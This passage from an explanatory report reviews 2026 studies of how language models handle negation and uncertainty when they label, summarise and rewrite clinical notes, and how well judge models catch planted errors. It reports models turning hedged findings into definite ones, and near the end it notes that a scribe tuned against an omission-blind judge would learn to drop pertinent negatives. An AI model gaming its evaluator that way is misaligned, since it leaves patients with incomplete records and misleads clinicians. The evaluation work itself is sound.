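The 22-point gain mostly measures the value of having the patient's record at all, because the comparison model had no information about the patient and could answer faithfully only by saying that it did not know. The routed graph scored 8.8 points higher than a system that retrieved ordinary passages, on 362 questions graded by the keyword scorer. One of the two physicians rated the routed graph 30 points better and the other rated it two points better, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.36). Stinard made this comparison the main result only after outside reviewers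 objected that the author had designed the test, built the system and judged the answers. Stinard has also founded a company that is exploring uses of the technology.

How a scorer treats "I don't know" matters as much as the choice of judge. An earlier version of the scorer accepted some answers such as "insufficient information in the notes", and the model without notes scored about 50%. When Stinard changed the scorer to reject them, that model's score fell to 21.8%. A faithfulness test needs questions that the source does not answer, and it has to give a model credit for saying that the source does not answer them.

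Stinard ran the routed graph with six models from 2025 and 2026, including open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table compares their keyword scores in five categories with Stinard's ratings of Opus 4.6. Stinard made those ratings without knowing which system produced each answer. All the scores are for the version that was told the question type.

| Category | Six models, keyword scorer | Opus 4.6, keyword scorer | Opus 4.6, rated fully correct by Stinard |
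|---|---|---|---|
| negation | 65–86% | 82% | 3 of 5 |
| uncertainty | 30–50% | 50% | 15 of 20 |
| conditional | 15–45% | 45% | 8 of 10 |
| family history | 33–83% | 57% | 8 of 10 |
| current conditions | 56–70% | 70% | 10 of 15 |

The hand ratings show that the keyword scores for uncertainty are a poor measure of how well these models read hedged statements. By keyword score, the models handle negation well and uncertainty badly, the same pattern as in the 2010 competition. When answers were rated by hand, however, Opus did at least as well on uncertainty and conditional statements as on negation, though there are too few ratings to establish a different order. In three of the categories (uncertainty, conditional and family history), the keyword scorer accepted any answer that contained a typical word, such as "if" for a conditional question, and ignored the reference answer.

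### Reference answers that were wrong

The reference answers were a larger problem. Stinard's software had generated them from the notes, and a first check led to 54 corrections. Stinard then audited 120 of the 400 questions and judged 56% of the reference answers to be less than fully correct, including just under 30% that were wrong. The two outside physicians reviewed a smaller set and found faults in 61% and 64% of the answers.

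The defect rate was 100% for questions about changes between hospital stays, 63% for past conditions, 60% for uncertainty, 50% for negation and 30% for family history. The questions about change compared the wrong lists, treating drugs given only in hospital as if the patient had gone home with them. Many of the other faults are failures to read assertion status:

- A note said "edema, likely due to noncompliance", meaning that the patient's legs were swollen, probably because she had not followed her treatment. The reference answer said it was uncertain whether she had swelling. The doctor doubted the cause, not the swelling.
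- An examination had found swelling in both legs, but the reference answer said there was none.
- The software had recorded a fever as a finding because the discharge instructions told the patient to call if she had one.

Any test of overstated certainty should have a separate rule for whether a hedge such as "likely" applies to a condition or only to its cause. If a note hedges only the cause of a patient's leg swelling, a summary that says "she has leg swelling" is faithful to the note, even though the hedge appears next to "swelling".

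Eight reference answers, all drawn from family history sections, wrongly attributed a relative's disease to the patient: colon cancer in three cases, breast cancer in two, lung cancer in two and high blood pressure in one. Seven of them were for the 50 questions about current conditions (14%). The scoring would penalize a model for correctly saying that the patient did not have colon cancer and reward it for repeating the error. Stinard removed the eight answers from one of the main comparisons, which reduced the gain only from 40.0 to 39.5 points, but left them in the published dataset.

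The small change shows that eight errors hardly affect an average, not that the references are safe to use. The software that wrote them seems to have used the same labelling rules as the graph, so a system could repeat a labelling mistake and be marked correct. Stinard argues that the faults did not inflate the result, because in the hand ratings the routed graph's lead was larger (41 points instead of 35) on items with a sound reference. That is reasonable evidence about the direction of the result, but it doesn't validate the absolute scores or the comparisons between categories whose defect rates range from 30% to 100%. Fox and colleagues found errors in clinicians' own notes too, so replacing the software with people would reduce this problem but not remove it.

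### Denied symptoms recorded as present

A system can have a good scheme for representing negation and still lose the negation when facts are entered. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a program that suggests diagnoses to doctors who have no specialist to consult. The program assigns each symptom +1 if the patient has it, −1 if the patient denies it and 0 if the record does not mention it. The third value matters because a database that lists only the symptoms a patient has cannot distinguish "no cough" from a cough that nobody asked about.

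The program first uses a language model to rewrite the case as a list of present symptoms and a list of symptoms the patient denies. Software then matches each phrase to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms, by exact wording or closeness of meaning. The program compares the resulting values with the typical symptoms of each disease.

Singh ran a version of this pipeline on 750 published case reports and found 26 cases in which the matching step had turned a denied symptom into a positive term. "Denied: hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis". "Denied: pain" became "Pain insensitivity", a rare disorder in which people cannot feel pain. "No remarkable family history" became "hereditary fructose intolerance". Each of these then counted as evidence that the patient had the symptom. Singh doesn't give the total number of denied symptoms,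 so the error rate is unknown. The errors probably occurred because matching by closeness of meaning selects terms on the same subject, and a denial is on the same subject as the thing denied.

The opposite error appears in a case Singh examined closely, that of a 64-year-old woman with sarcoidosis, a disease that causes clumps of inflamed tissue. The program listed seven symptoms as absent, but six of them, including cough, fever and weight loss, were not denied anywhere in the report. The language model had inferred their absence while writing the list.

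These invented denials changed the result, because one of the program's scores subtracts points for them:

Score = (symptoms that fit the disease − symptoms that contradict it) / symptoms in the disease's profile

The score for sarcoidosis, the correct diagnosis, was −0.024, which ranked it last. When a researcher removed the six invented denials, the score rose to 0.073. Adding an enlarged spleen, which a scan in the report implied, raised it to 0.098 and moved sarcoidosis to first place. These scores fit a profile of 41 symptoms, in which three matches and four contradictions give −1/41, three matches alone give 3/41, and the spleen makes it 4/41. If the score was calculated this way, sarcoidosis often causes four of the six symptoms that were wrongly denied.

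This is a single case, and the researcher who made the corrections knew the diagnosis. But the language model, given the same case, had named sarcoidosis as the most likely disease from the start. It would have passed a test that checked only its final answer, even though six false denials were still in the patient's record.

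## Rewriting experiments: whether models keep negation and doubt

Unlike a labeling task, a request for a summary doesn't direct a model's attention to words like "possible" or "denies". The model has to notice them unprompted and carry them into a new sentence while deciding what to leave out. *Possible or Definite?* tests this by having three language models rewrite 1,200 clinical documents and comparing how certain each condition was in the source and in the rewrite.

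### Five levels of doubt

The documents are sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports, plus whole pathology reports. A program searched them for cue phrases and linked each cue to the condition it qualified. This produced 9,184 pairs, such as "possible" with "pneumonia", each assigned one of five levels.

| Level | What the writer conveys | Typical cues | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
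| certain absent | the patient does not have it | "no", "denies" | 3,233 | 35% |
| probable present | more likely present than absent | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 | 23% |
| possible present | one reasonable possibility | "possible", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 | 29% |
| indeterminate | the evidence cannot settle it | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 | 5% |
| non-asserted | something to check or rule out | "rule out", "?" | 706 | 8% |

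The scheme has no level for a condition that is definitely present, because a plain statement has no cue for the program to find. It also doesn't cover past conditions or relatives' illnesses, so a summary that described Mrs A's past pneumonia as current would lose no marks.

The researchers used rules to find the pairs so that they would not be testing language models against labels written by another language model. They favoured documents that covered many levels and excluded any that covered only one, so their results describe documents with more doubt than usual.

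### The tasks and the measures

For every document, each model wrote a short handover summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. It did both tasks under two prompts. The plain prompt described only the task. The strict prompt also told the model to use only information in the source, to add nothing, and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

The researchers scored the results with five measures, which are easiest to see on an invented example with eight pairs.

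| Source | Level | Rewrite | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no pneumothorax" | certain absent | "no pneumothorax" | same level |
| "denies fever" | certain absent | "no fever" | same level |
| "possible pulmonary embolism" | possible | "pulmonary embolism" | restated as definite |
| "possible heart failure" | possible | "probable heart failure" | more certain, but still hedged |
| "likely pneumonia" | probable | "possible pneumonia" | more hedged |
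| "no pleural effusion" | certain absent | "the lungs are clear" | condition not named |
| "liver lesion is indeterminate" | indeterminate | nothing | condition not named |
| "rule out tuberculosis" | non-asserted | nothing | condition not named |

The first measure is the share of conditions that appear in the rewrite at all.

Target retained rate = 5/8 = 62.5%

The other four apply only to the five conditions that survived.

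Uncertainty retained rate (same level) = 2/5 = 40%

Certainty assertion rate (cue gone, condition stated as definite) = 1/5 = 20%

Partial certainty rate (more certain, but still hedged) = 1/5 = 20%

Over-hedging rate (less certain) = 1/5 = 20%

Two of these measures combine very different errors. The certainty assertion rate counts both overstated certainty ("possible pneumonia" rewritten as "pneumonia") and reversed negation ("no pneumonia" rewritten as "pneumonia"). The partial certainty rate has a similar problem because the scale treats "certain absent" as its most certain level, so rewriting "possible embolism" as "no embolism" counts as a move towards certainty, just like rewriting it as "probable embolism".

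### The results

The table gives percentages under the plain prompt, then under the strict one.

| Model | Rewrite | Conditions retained | Same level | Restated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | for patients | 32.8 → 36.6 | 33.6 → 43.4 | 45.0 → 40.1 |
| | for clinicians | 55.3 → 67.8 | 43.3 → 62.5 | 41.9 → 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | for patients | 46.5 → 48.4 | 39.0 → 46.1 | 42.7 → 37.0 |
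| | for clinicians | 50.0 → 62.5 | 45.6 → 62.5 | 38.1 → 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | for patients | 48.1 → 50.6 | 37.8 → 47.7 | 42.8 → 34.4 |
| | for clinicians | 53.4 → 59.2 | 44.4 → 56.2 | 37.9 → 29.3 |

Under the plain prompt, the models kept the original level of doubt for fewer than half of the retained conditions and stated about two in five as definite. Only 4% to 6% became more certain but stayed hedged, and 1% to 2% became more hedged.

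The strict prompt helped in all six comparisons, and much more with clinicians' summaries than with patients' versions. Some of the gain comes from a larger denominator, the number of conditions retained. Under the plain prompt, Claude Haiku's patient versions retained 32.8% of the conditions in the source and restated 45.0% of those as definite, or 14.8% of all the conditions. Under the strict prompt, they retained 36.6% and restated 40.1% of those as definite, or 14.7% of all the conditions. Patients would have read almost exactly the same number of wrongly definite statements under both prompts, but more correct ones under the strict prompt.

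The same multiplication gives the share of the source's pairs that appeared in the rewrite with the right level. It was highest, at 42%, for Claude Haiku's clinician summaries under the strict prompt, and lowest, at 11%, for its patient versions under the plain prompt. A short summary has to leave things out, so dropping a condition is not necessarily a mistake, but readers may assume that an unmentioned condition is absent. According to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2026), it is often unclear whether a finding missing from a radiology report is absent or just unmentioned. A summary that drops "possible pulmonary embolism" could therefore read as if nobody suspected one.

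The researchers also calculated BERTScore, a common measure that uses a neural network to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. It was between 82% and 85% under the plain prompt and about two points higher under the strict one, while the share of conditions at the right level rose by 7 to 19 points. Removing "possible" changes one word in a long text, so it barely affects a score based on overall similarity.

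### Asking about the cue directly

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a short extract and the definitions, and asked it to classify 500 of the pairs, 100 from each level. It got 78% right. Its F1 was 0.95 for "certain absent" but 0.72 for "probable" and 0.67 for "possible", the label that was also hard for the annotators and programs of 2010.

The model did better on the two hedged levels when the prompt contained two to five pairs at once. Its F1 rose to 0.83 for "probable" and 0.76 for "possible", perhaps because the contrast made the boundary clearer. It also ranked the pairs by certainty, and got the whole order right for 86% of the sets of two and 48% of the sets of five. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, so 48% is far better than chance.

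The researchers conclude that the model can recognise doubt but does not prioritise keeping it when it rewrites. That is plausible, and suggests that a good score on a labelling test is weak evidence about a model's summaries. The 78% may even be too low. The cues "possible" and "could be" appear in the lists for both "possible" and "non-asserted", but the prompt told the model to use "non-asserted" only when the text did not express a current possibility. The model could therefore follow its instructions and still be marked wrong.

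### How far to trust "two in five"

The rewriting figures depend on a program finding the right pairs in the source. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct, with a kappa of 0.61. They checked the condition and the cue, but not whether the level suited the sentence.

The more serious problem is that the researchers do not explain how they decided which level a rewrite gave each condition. They describe only how they searched for the condition, by its name, a variant of the name or a synonym in a medical vocabulary. If they used the same cue lists to assign the level, many faithful rewrites would have counted as errors. The full list for "certain absent" includes neither "not" nor "without" on its own, and the list for "possible" includes "may be" and "might be" but not "may" or "might" alone. "You do not have pneumonia" and "you might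 have pneumonia" would then both have counted as definite statements that the patient has pneumonia.

A paraphrase such as "the lungs are clear" would do less damage. It doesn't name the condition, so the pair would count as dropped rather than as a lost negation.

Patients' versions use more everyday wording than clinicians' summaries, and they scored worse for every model. This fits the suspicion about the cue lists, but also the researchers' explanation that heavier rewriting loses more of the source's doubt. The strict prompt told models to stay close to the original level of detail, which would encourage them to copy the source's cues. A scoring method that relied on cue lists would rate that copying higher.

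The paper doesn't break the results down by level, although 35% of the pairs are plain negations. Suppose the models never lost a negation and the retained conditions had the same mix of levels as the source. The definite restatements would then all come from the other 65%, and the rate for doubtful conditions would be

0.38 / 0.65 = 58% to 0.45 / 0.65 = 69%

If the models lost negations as often as hedges, they would have reversed about two in five of the negations they kept. That is hard to believe of models like Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recognised almost every negation when asked. The true rate of overstated certainty could be higher than the headline figure, or much lower if the scorer misread the rewrites.

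The four outcome rates should also add up to 100%, as they do in the invented example. The paper's rates add up to between 84% and 93%, and it doesn't explain the rest.

### A second test, with newer models

All three models in that study date from 2025, and none was its maker's strongest. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models and did not use cue lists. They gave models 397 sentences from scientific papers to paraphrase or rewrite as news, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports to paraphrase or simplify for a patient. They chose the X-ray sentences so that half expressed doubt.

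GPT-5.4 mini, acting as the judge, compared the unlabeled source and rewrite and rated on a five-point scale which stated its main finding more confidently. It repeated the comparison with the order swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two ratings favored different texts. Their main measure is the share of rewrites that the judge rated either more or less certain than the source. The table shows this share for five models, with the share that became more certain in brackets.

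| Model | Science rewritten as news | X-ray sentences paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40% (15%) | 11% (10%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% (15%) | 19% (16%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% (50%) | 29% (20%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% (32%) | 27% (17%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% (50%) | 19% (16%) |

Every model changed the certainty of many sentences. In the X-ray paraphrases, the models mostly increased certainty, but Llama 3.3, one of the smaller models, more often reduced it. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus was clearly better than Claude Haiku on news but only slightly better on X-rays, and GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version on both.

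These figures depend on what counts as a change. When Belem and colleagues counted only the news rewrites that the judge rated "clearly" more or less certain, the rates fell to between 4% and 16%. An older classifier, used as a check, found changes in 4% to 13% of X-ray paraphrases, compared with the judge's 11% to 38% for the same six models. As with the judge, nearly all of these changes were towards certainty.

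People also find these comparisons hard. The researchers asked 129 people to compare 240 pairs of texts and found low agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was about 0.25). The judge's answers correlated better with the group's average than a typical person's did, at 0.47 against 0.34, which is a reasonable argument for using it. But all 240 pairs were about science, and on the X-ray sentences the judge made at least one odd choice. The source said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The judge called the rewrite clearly more certain, although both sentences leave the question open.

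The judge is also of little use for detecting changes in negation. "There is a pneumothorax" is just as confident as "There is no pneumothorax", so a rewrite that reversed the finding could pass as unchanged.

### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so the age of the models cannot explain why the results differ so much. In *Possible or Definite?*, it restated 45% of the retained conditions as definite when writing for patients. When it rewrote whole sets of X-ray findings for Belem and colleagues, the judge found only 2.8% of the sentences more certain than before.

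Some of the gap comes from the different denominators. The first figure covers only conditions with a cue, while the second covers every sentence, including those with no doubt to remove. The X-ray findings averaged about six sentences. If one in six sentences expressed doubt, and all the changes were to those sentences, then 2.8% of all sentences would be about 17% of the doubtful ones. If two in six did, it would be about 8%.

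That still leaves a large difference. The documents in *Possible or Definite?* were much longer, averaging 572 words against about 70, and a model has to compress a long document more. Its summary prompts also asked for brevity, while the prompts for X-ray findings kept the rewrite to roughly the length of the source or asked for a list of observations. The models in the first study also always picked the most likely next word, a setting that increased the distortion of science sentences in the second. The rest of the difference may come from faithful rewrites that were misread in the first study.

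Both studies found that models add certainty more often than they remove it. The rate at which they add certainty in ordinary clinical summaries is unsettled, and two in five is probably too high for short reports.

### Science and news

Outside medicine the problem was larger. Even when models only had to paraphrase one sentence from a scientific paper, the judge found that the certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases. Every model did worse on the news versions. Claude and Gemini often adopted the style of science journalism, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", which don't express the doubt that "may" or "suggests" would.

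The dataset also included news texts that journalists had written about the same findings. The judge found a change in 24% of these, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is loose, because the journalists had the whole paper and did not have to match one sentence, but it suggests that the models were not just imitating an average journalist.

Shortening a sentence could remove its hedges, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to overstate certainty. But even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models made about half of the sentences more certain. Researchers testing faithfulness therefore can't assume that models lose hedges only because they shorten the text.

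They also had models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarise each in a single sentence. Between 15% and 25% of the claims the models kept had changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human readers, so these figures are weaker evidence than those for single sentences.

### Instructions and repeated rewriting

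Belem and colleagues also tried telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to invent anything and to keep the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of rewrites that changed the degree of certainty fell from 51% to 40% for science paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the bias towards certainty had mostly gone. A test that reported only the average change in certainty would miss the remaining errors, because the overstatements and understatements would cancel out.

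When models paraphrased their own X-ray sentences five times, the share that Claude Haiku had made more certain rose from 20% to 40%. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present", and each change was small enough for a reader to overlook. The science sentences changed mostly in the first rewrite and then stayed roughly the same. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedging words, so the models may have had more hedges to weaken or remove. Hospitals create the same kind of chain when they summarise earlier summaries.

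### Changing a word in the source

Another way to test a model is to change one term in the source and see whether the output changes too. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, did this with 300 radiology reports and a radiologist-checked dictionary of 247 terms. In one report they changed "no evidence" of an inflamed gallbladder to "cannot exclude". A faithful summary for the patient should say that doctors can't rule out inflammation. A model that followed the usual wording of such reports instead would wrongly reassure the patient.

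Six models summarised the original and altered reports. The best, GPT-5 mini, failed to reflect 22% of the changes to words about the radiologist's certainty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to reflect 20%. They missed fewer changes to disease names, 8% and 12% respectively.

These rates may be too high. GPT-5 listed the differences it found between the two summaries, and a program then searched that list for the altered word. The 52% failure rate for "suspicious" might therefore include summaries that replaced it with "worrying", if GPT-5 listed only "worrying".

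The judge also rated whether each summary kept the right degree of certainty overall, and GPT-5 mini passed about 85% of the time when the researchers had swapped terms. Two radiologists rated 105 summaries on the same question, and their agreement was 0.50, measured as the average of the F1 scores for "kept" and "not kept". That sounds moderate, but it is what chance would produce. If two raters each answer "kept" for a share *p* of the summaries, without reading them, then on average

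F1 for "kept" = *p*

F1 for "not kept" = 1 − *p*

Average = (*p* + 1 − *p*) / 2 = 0.50

The judge's agreement with the radiologists was hardly better, at 0.52 and 0.54, so the 85% reflects little more than this one judge's verdicts. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because a second judge model produced much the same order. The raters probably disagreed partly because they gave a single verdict on a whole summary, which may contain several findings with different degrees of certainty. Rating one finding at a time would probably improve agreement.

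### Clinical notes rephrased by the million

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small open models paraphrase 4.6 million hospital notes to see whether the paraphrases could serve as training data. Each model rephrased the notes once as a whole and once in pieces of about 150 words.

The researchers first trained programs to make predictions from either the original or the rephrased notes. Programs trained and tested on the rephrased notes predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions about as well as those that used the originals, but did worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on detail. As with BERTScore, a good result on a broad task is weak evidence that assertion status was preserved. Patients with "possible sepsis" and patients with "sepsis" are both very ill, so a program that predicts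 deaths may lose little accuracy if the word "possible" disappears.

The researchers split 25 notes and their paraphrases into atomic facts and had Gemini 2.5 check the two sets against each other, which gave precision and recall for each model.

| Model | Notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | all 25, rephrased whole | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| | five longest, rephrased whole | 0.90 | 0.31 |
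| | five longest, in pieces | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | all 25, rephrased whole | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| | five longest, rephrased whole | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| | five longest, in pieces | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Llama lost more than two thirds of the facts in the longest notes, even though the task was to paraphrase them, not shorten them. Paraphrasing the notes in pieces recovered most of the lost facts but introduced more errors, because a model that sees only part of a note may guess at what the rest contains. Both effects matter for assertion status. For example, splitting a note may separate a heading such as "Family History" from the diseases listed under it.

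One of the researchers then sorted example errors into types. In one example, the note called an infarction likely, but the paraphrase said an MRI scan had confirmed it. In others, a current smoker became a former smoker, and a patient whose notes mentioned tobacco became a non-smoker. The most common type, "misinterpretation of clinical context", includes the infarction error but also a paraphrase that named the wrong kind of therapist. Counting how often the models removed doubt would therefore require sorting the errors again. With 25 notes and one person sorting, the study shows that such errors occur but not how often.

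### Negations that the source never contained

Rewriting can also add negative statements missing from the source. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' own accounts of their illness in the style of a clinical case. The rewrites often included stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" that the patient had not mentioned. For accounts in a marked personal voice, 34% of the rewrites also gave a specific age that the account did not contain, typically about eight years off. The models seem to have filled in what a case description normally includes.

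An invented "no known drug allergies" is dangerous because a doctor may rely on it when prescribing. The measures in *Possible or Definite?* would not detect it, since they all trace conditions from the source to the rewrite. To find invented negatives, a tester has to check each negative statement in the output against the source.

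## Planted-error tests of automatic judges

Several of the rewriting studies relied on a judge model to decide whether a rewrite had changed the meaning of its source, and some of the judges' decisions were odd. A planted-error test checks the judge itself. Researchers introduce one error into a note that agrees with its source, so they know the right answer, and then check whether the judge detects the error.

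### Two ways to score a judge

In paired scoring, the judge scores the correct note and the flawed copy separately. It succeeds if the flawed copy gets the lower score, and a tie counts as half a success.

Paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed copy scored lower + half of the ties) / all pairs

A judge that guesses scores about 0.5. In single-note scoring, the judge sees one note and decides whether to flag it, which gives two figures.

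Detection rate = flawed notes flagged / all flawed notes

False-alarm rate = correct notes flagged / all correct notes

Only single-note scoring matches real use, because a hospital checking an AI-written note has no perfect copy to compare it with. A judge can do perfectly on pairs and still be of little help, as in this invented example with scores out of 10:

| Patient | Correct summary | Flawed summary |
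|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 8 |

The judge scores the correct summary above the flawed one in every pair, so its paired discrimination is 1. But if the hospital flags every summary that scores 7 or less, it catches only two of the three flawed summaries and also flags patient B's correct one. Raising the cut-off to 8 catches all three flawed summaries but also flags two of the three correct ones.

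### Finding notes that are correct to begin with

Fox and colleagues used both methods to test judges of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, with the transcript as the source. Researchers often use the clinician-written notes in two public collections as the reference standard, but the team audited 98 of these notes and found material errors in all of them, meaning errors that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The notes averaged 10.7 such errors for British general practice consultations and 7.1 for American clinic visits.

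The table adds up the material errors in both collections.

| Kind of error in the clinicians' notes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| fact missing from the note | 495 | 56% |
| fact recorded wrongly | 196 | 22% |
| statement the transcript doesn't support | 102 | 12% |
| doubt turned into certainty | 93 | 10% |

The last row averages nearly one case per note. In those cases, a model that preserves the doctor's uncertainty will lose marks for disagreeing with the reference.

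The 100% figure depends on strict auditing by a single model. The British notes are also terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. In a separate test, the team's extraction method recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for other consultations. That is good evidence that the method finds facts, but it doesn't show that every criticism of a note was justified. The method also listed about 42 required facts per consultation where people had listed 24, so its standard for a complete note is higher than a person's.

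The team then had models repair the notes. After two rounds, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check. Some of the "correct" notes in the test therefore contain errors, and a judge that flags one of them may be right.

Removing a fact from a note was also difficult, because notes often repeat facts. Of 1,791 facts the team located, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. The team made 126 attempts to delete a fact completely and discarded the 55 that failed the checks, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the edited note read unnaturally. The finished set has 500 pairs. The main results use 495 of them (293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content), along with 112 correct notes.

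### Deciding which errors matter

The team graded each detail as critical, supporting or peripheral, because a test that treats a missing allergy like a missing hobby is a poor measure of safety. Two language models working without instructions agreed on 66% of 171 details, which corresponds to the kappa of 0.18 given earlier. Most of the disagreement was in one direction, as one model called 52 details supporting and the other called 37 of those critical.

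The team then wrote a rubric, a set of questions to answer in order:

1. Would a competent doctor plausibly do something different because of this error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does it remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, such as a missing allergy? If so, it is critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the record? If so, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

Two of the rubric's examples of critical errors are errors of assertion status. One is a "hedged impression hardened into certainty". The other is the omission of a pertinent negative that justifies the treatment, such as a patient's denial of heart symptoms that let the doctor treat chest pain as muscular.

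The rise in kappa to 0.66 did not come from a clean comparison. When the team repeated the original, harder comparison with the rubric, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the gain. The rubric also changed the grades, as one model called 51% of details critical without it and 64% with it. A clinician from outside the team later used the rubric to grade 12 errors in AI-written notes. The clinician matched the existing grade on nine and was one grade off on the other three, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

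### Judges catch additions and miss omissions

The eight judge designs combined three choices. The judge checked either only that the transcript supports the note or also that nothing important is missing. It either answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10. It was asked either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT model with reasoning turned off. The table's last two columns show single-note results for the notes with an omission and for the correct notes.

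| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| support only | yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| support only | yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| support only | score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| support only | score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
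| support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Four of the eight designs had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The other four did little better, at 0.54 to 0.63. Even the best design scored the flawed note lower in only 43% of the omission pairs. It scored the two notes equally in 41% and the flawed note higher in 16%.

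The single-note results are worse. The two designs that detected about 40% of omissions also flagged about a third of the correct notes, and the other designs flagged notes with and without omissions at nearly the same rate. Single-note scoring worked much better for added or altered content, where the simplest yes/no design flagged 84% of the affected notes at the same 8.9% false-alarm rate.

Fox and colleagues think this is because the judge can compare an added statement with the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check. They cite *AbsenceBench*, a test outside medicine in which models compared two versions of a document and found insertions much more reliably than deletions.

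Changing the judge's instructions about omissions helped only slightly. Composo, the team's employer, commercially uses a judge whose prompt includes a statement that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement did not improve detection, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%.

### Checking fact by fact

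To give the judge something to look for, the team built a program that turns the question "is anything missing?" into many small ones:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest for severity.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
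4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Before adopting the rule in step 4, the team averaged the results into a coverage score, but one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Correct notes scored 95.3% on average, against 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a subset of notes held back for testing, a cut-off on the coverage score caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule in step 4 caught 20.6% from the same answers, with the same number of false alarms.

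The other successful method was a single prompt, written by software that repeatedly revises a prompt based on the errors it produces. The prompt also has the model list the transcript's facts and then check each one. With reasoning turned on and every note scoring below 10 out of 10 flagged, it caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the program, but it returns only a score, while the program identifies the missing fact.

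If 100 of every 1,000 notes had an important omission, the program and the single prompt would both miss most of them. The program would flag about 25 of the 100, along with 24 correct notes, so about half of its flags would be right. The single prompt would flag 37 of the 100, along with 56 correct notes, so about 40% of its flags would be right.

The detection rates would be higher if only facts missing from the whole note counted as omissions. In 57 of the 293 pairs, the team deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. Without those pairs, the program's detection rate is 31% and the single prompt's is 44%.

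The program is weak at finding added or altered content, with a paired discrimination of 0.66. It checks whether the transcript's facts appear in the note, and an invented diagnosis doesn't change that. A tester also needs to check whether each claim in the note appears in the source.

### What happens to a dropped pertinent negative

Suppose an AI scribe summarises Mrs A's visit correctly but leaves out that she denies chest pain. The note supports every statement in the summary, so a judge that checks only for support will pass it. A judge asked whether anything is missing has to notice the omission without being told to look for chest pain. If the judge is given a list of facts that includes "no chest pain", it can look for that item in the summary.

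The program would flag the summary only if it had graded that fact as critical. It probably would grade the absence of chest pain as critical, since this affects how urgently a doctor investigates a breathless patient. It might grade a denied cough as only supporting, and then it would not flag the error. When the researchers let supporting facts trigger a flag too, detection rose to 59%, but the program also flagged 36% of the correct notes. The main results are not broken down by kind of fact, so the closest available figure for pertinent negatives is the detection rate for critical omissions, which was 40% for the program and 59% for the single prompt.

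The list must also record the status of each fact. If step 1 reduced "denies chest pain" to "chest pain", the program would mark a faithful summary as incomplete and might accept one that listed chest pain as present.

The usual judges' blind spot for omissions could also make scribes worse. If Mrs A denied having chest pain, a judge will probably catch a summary that says she has it, but will probably miss one that doesn't mention chest pain. Tuning a scribe to score well with such a judge would therefore teach it to leave negatives out.

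### How far to trust these results

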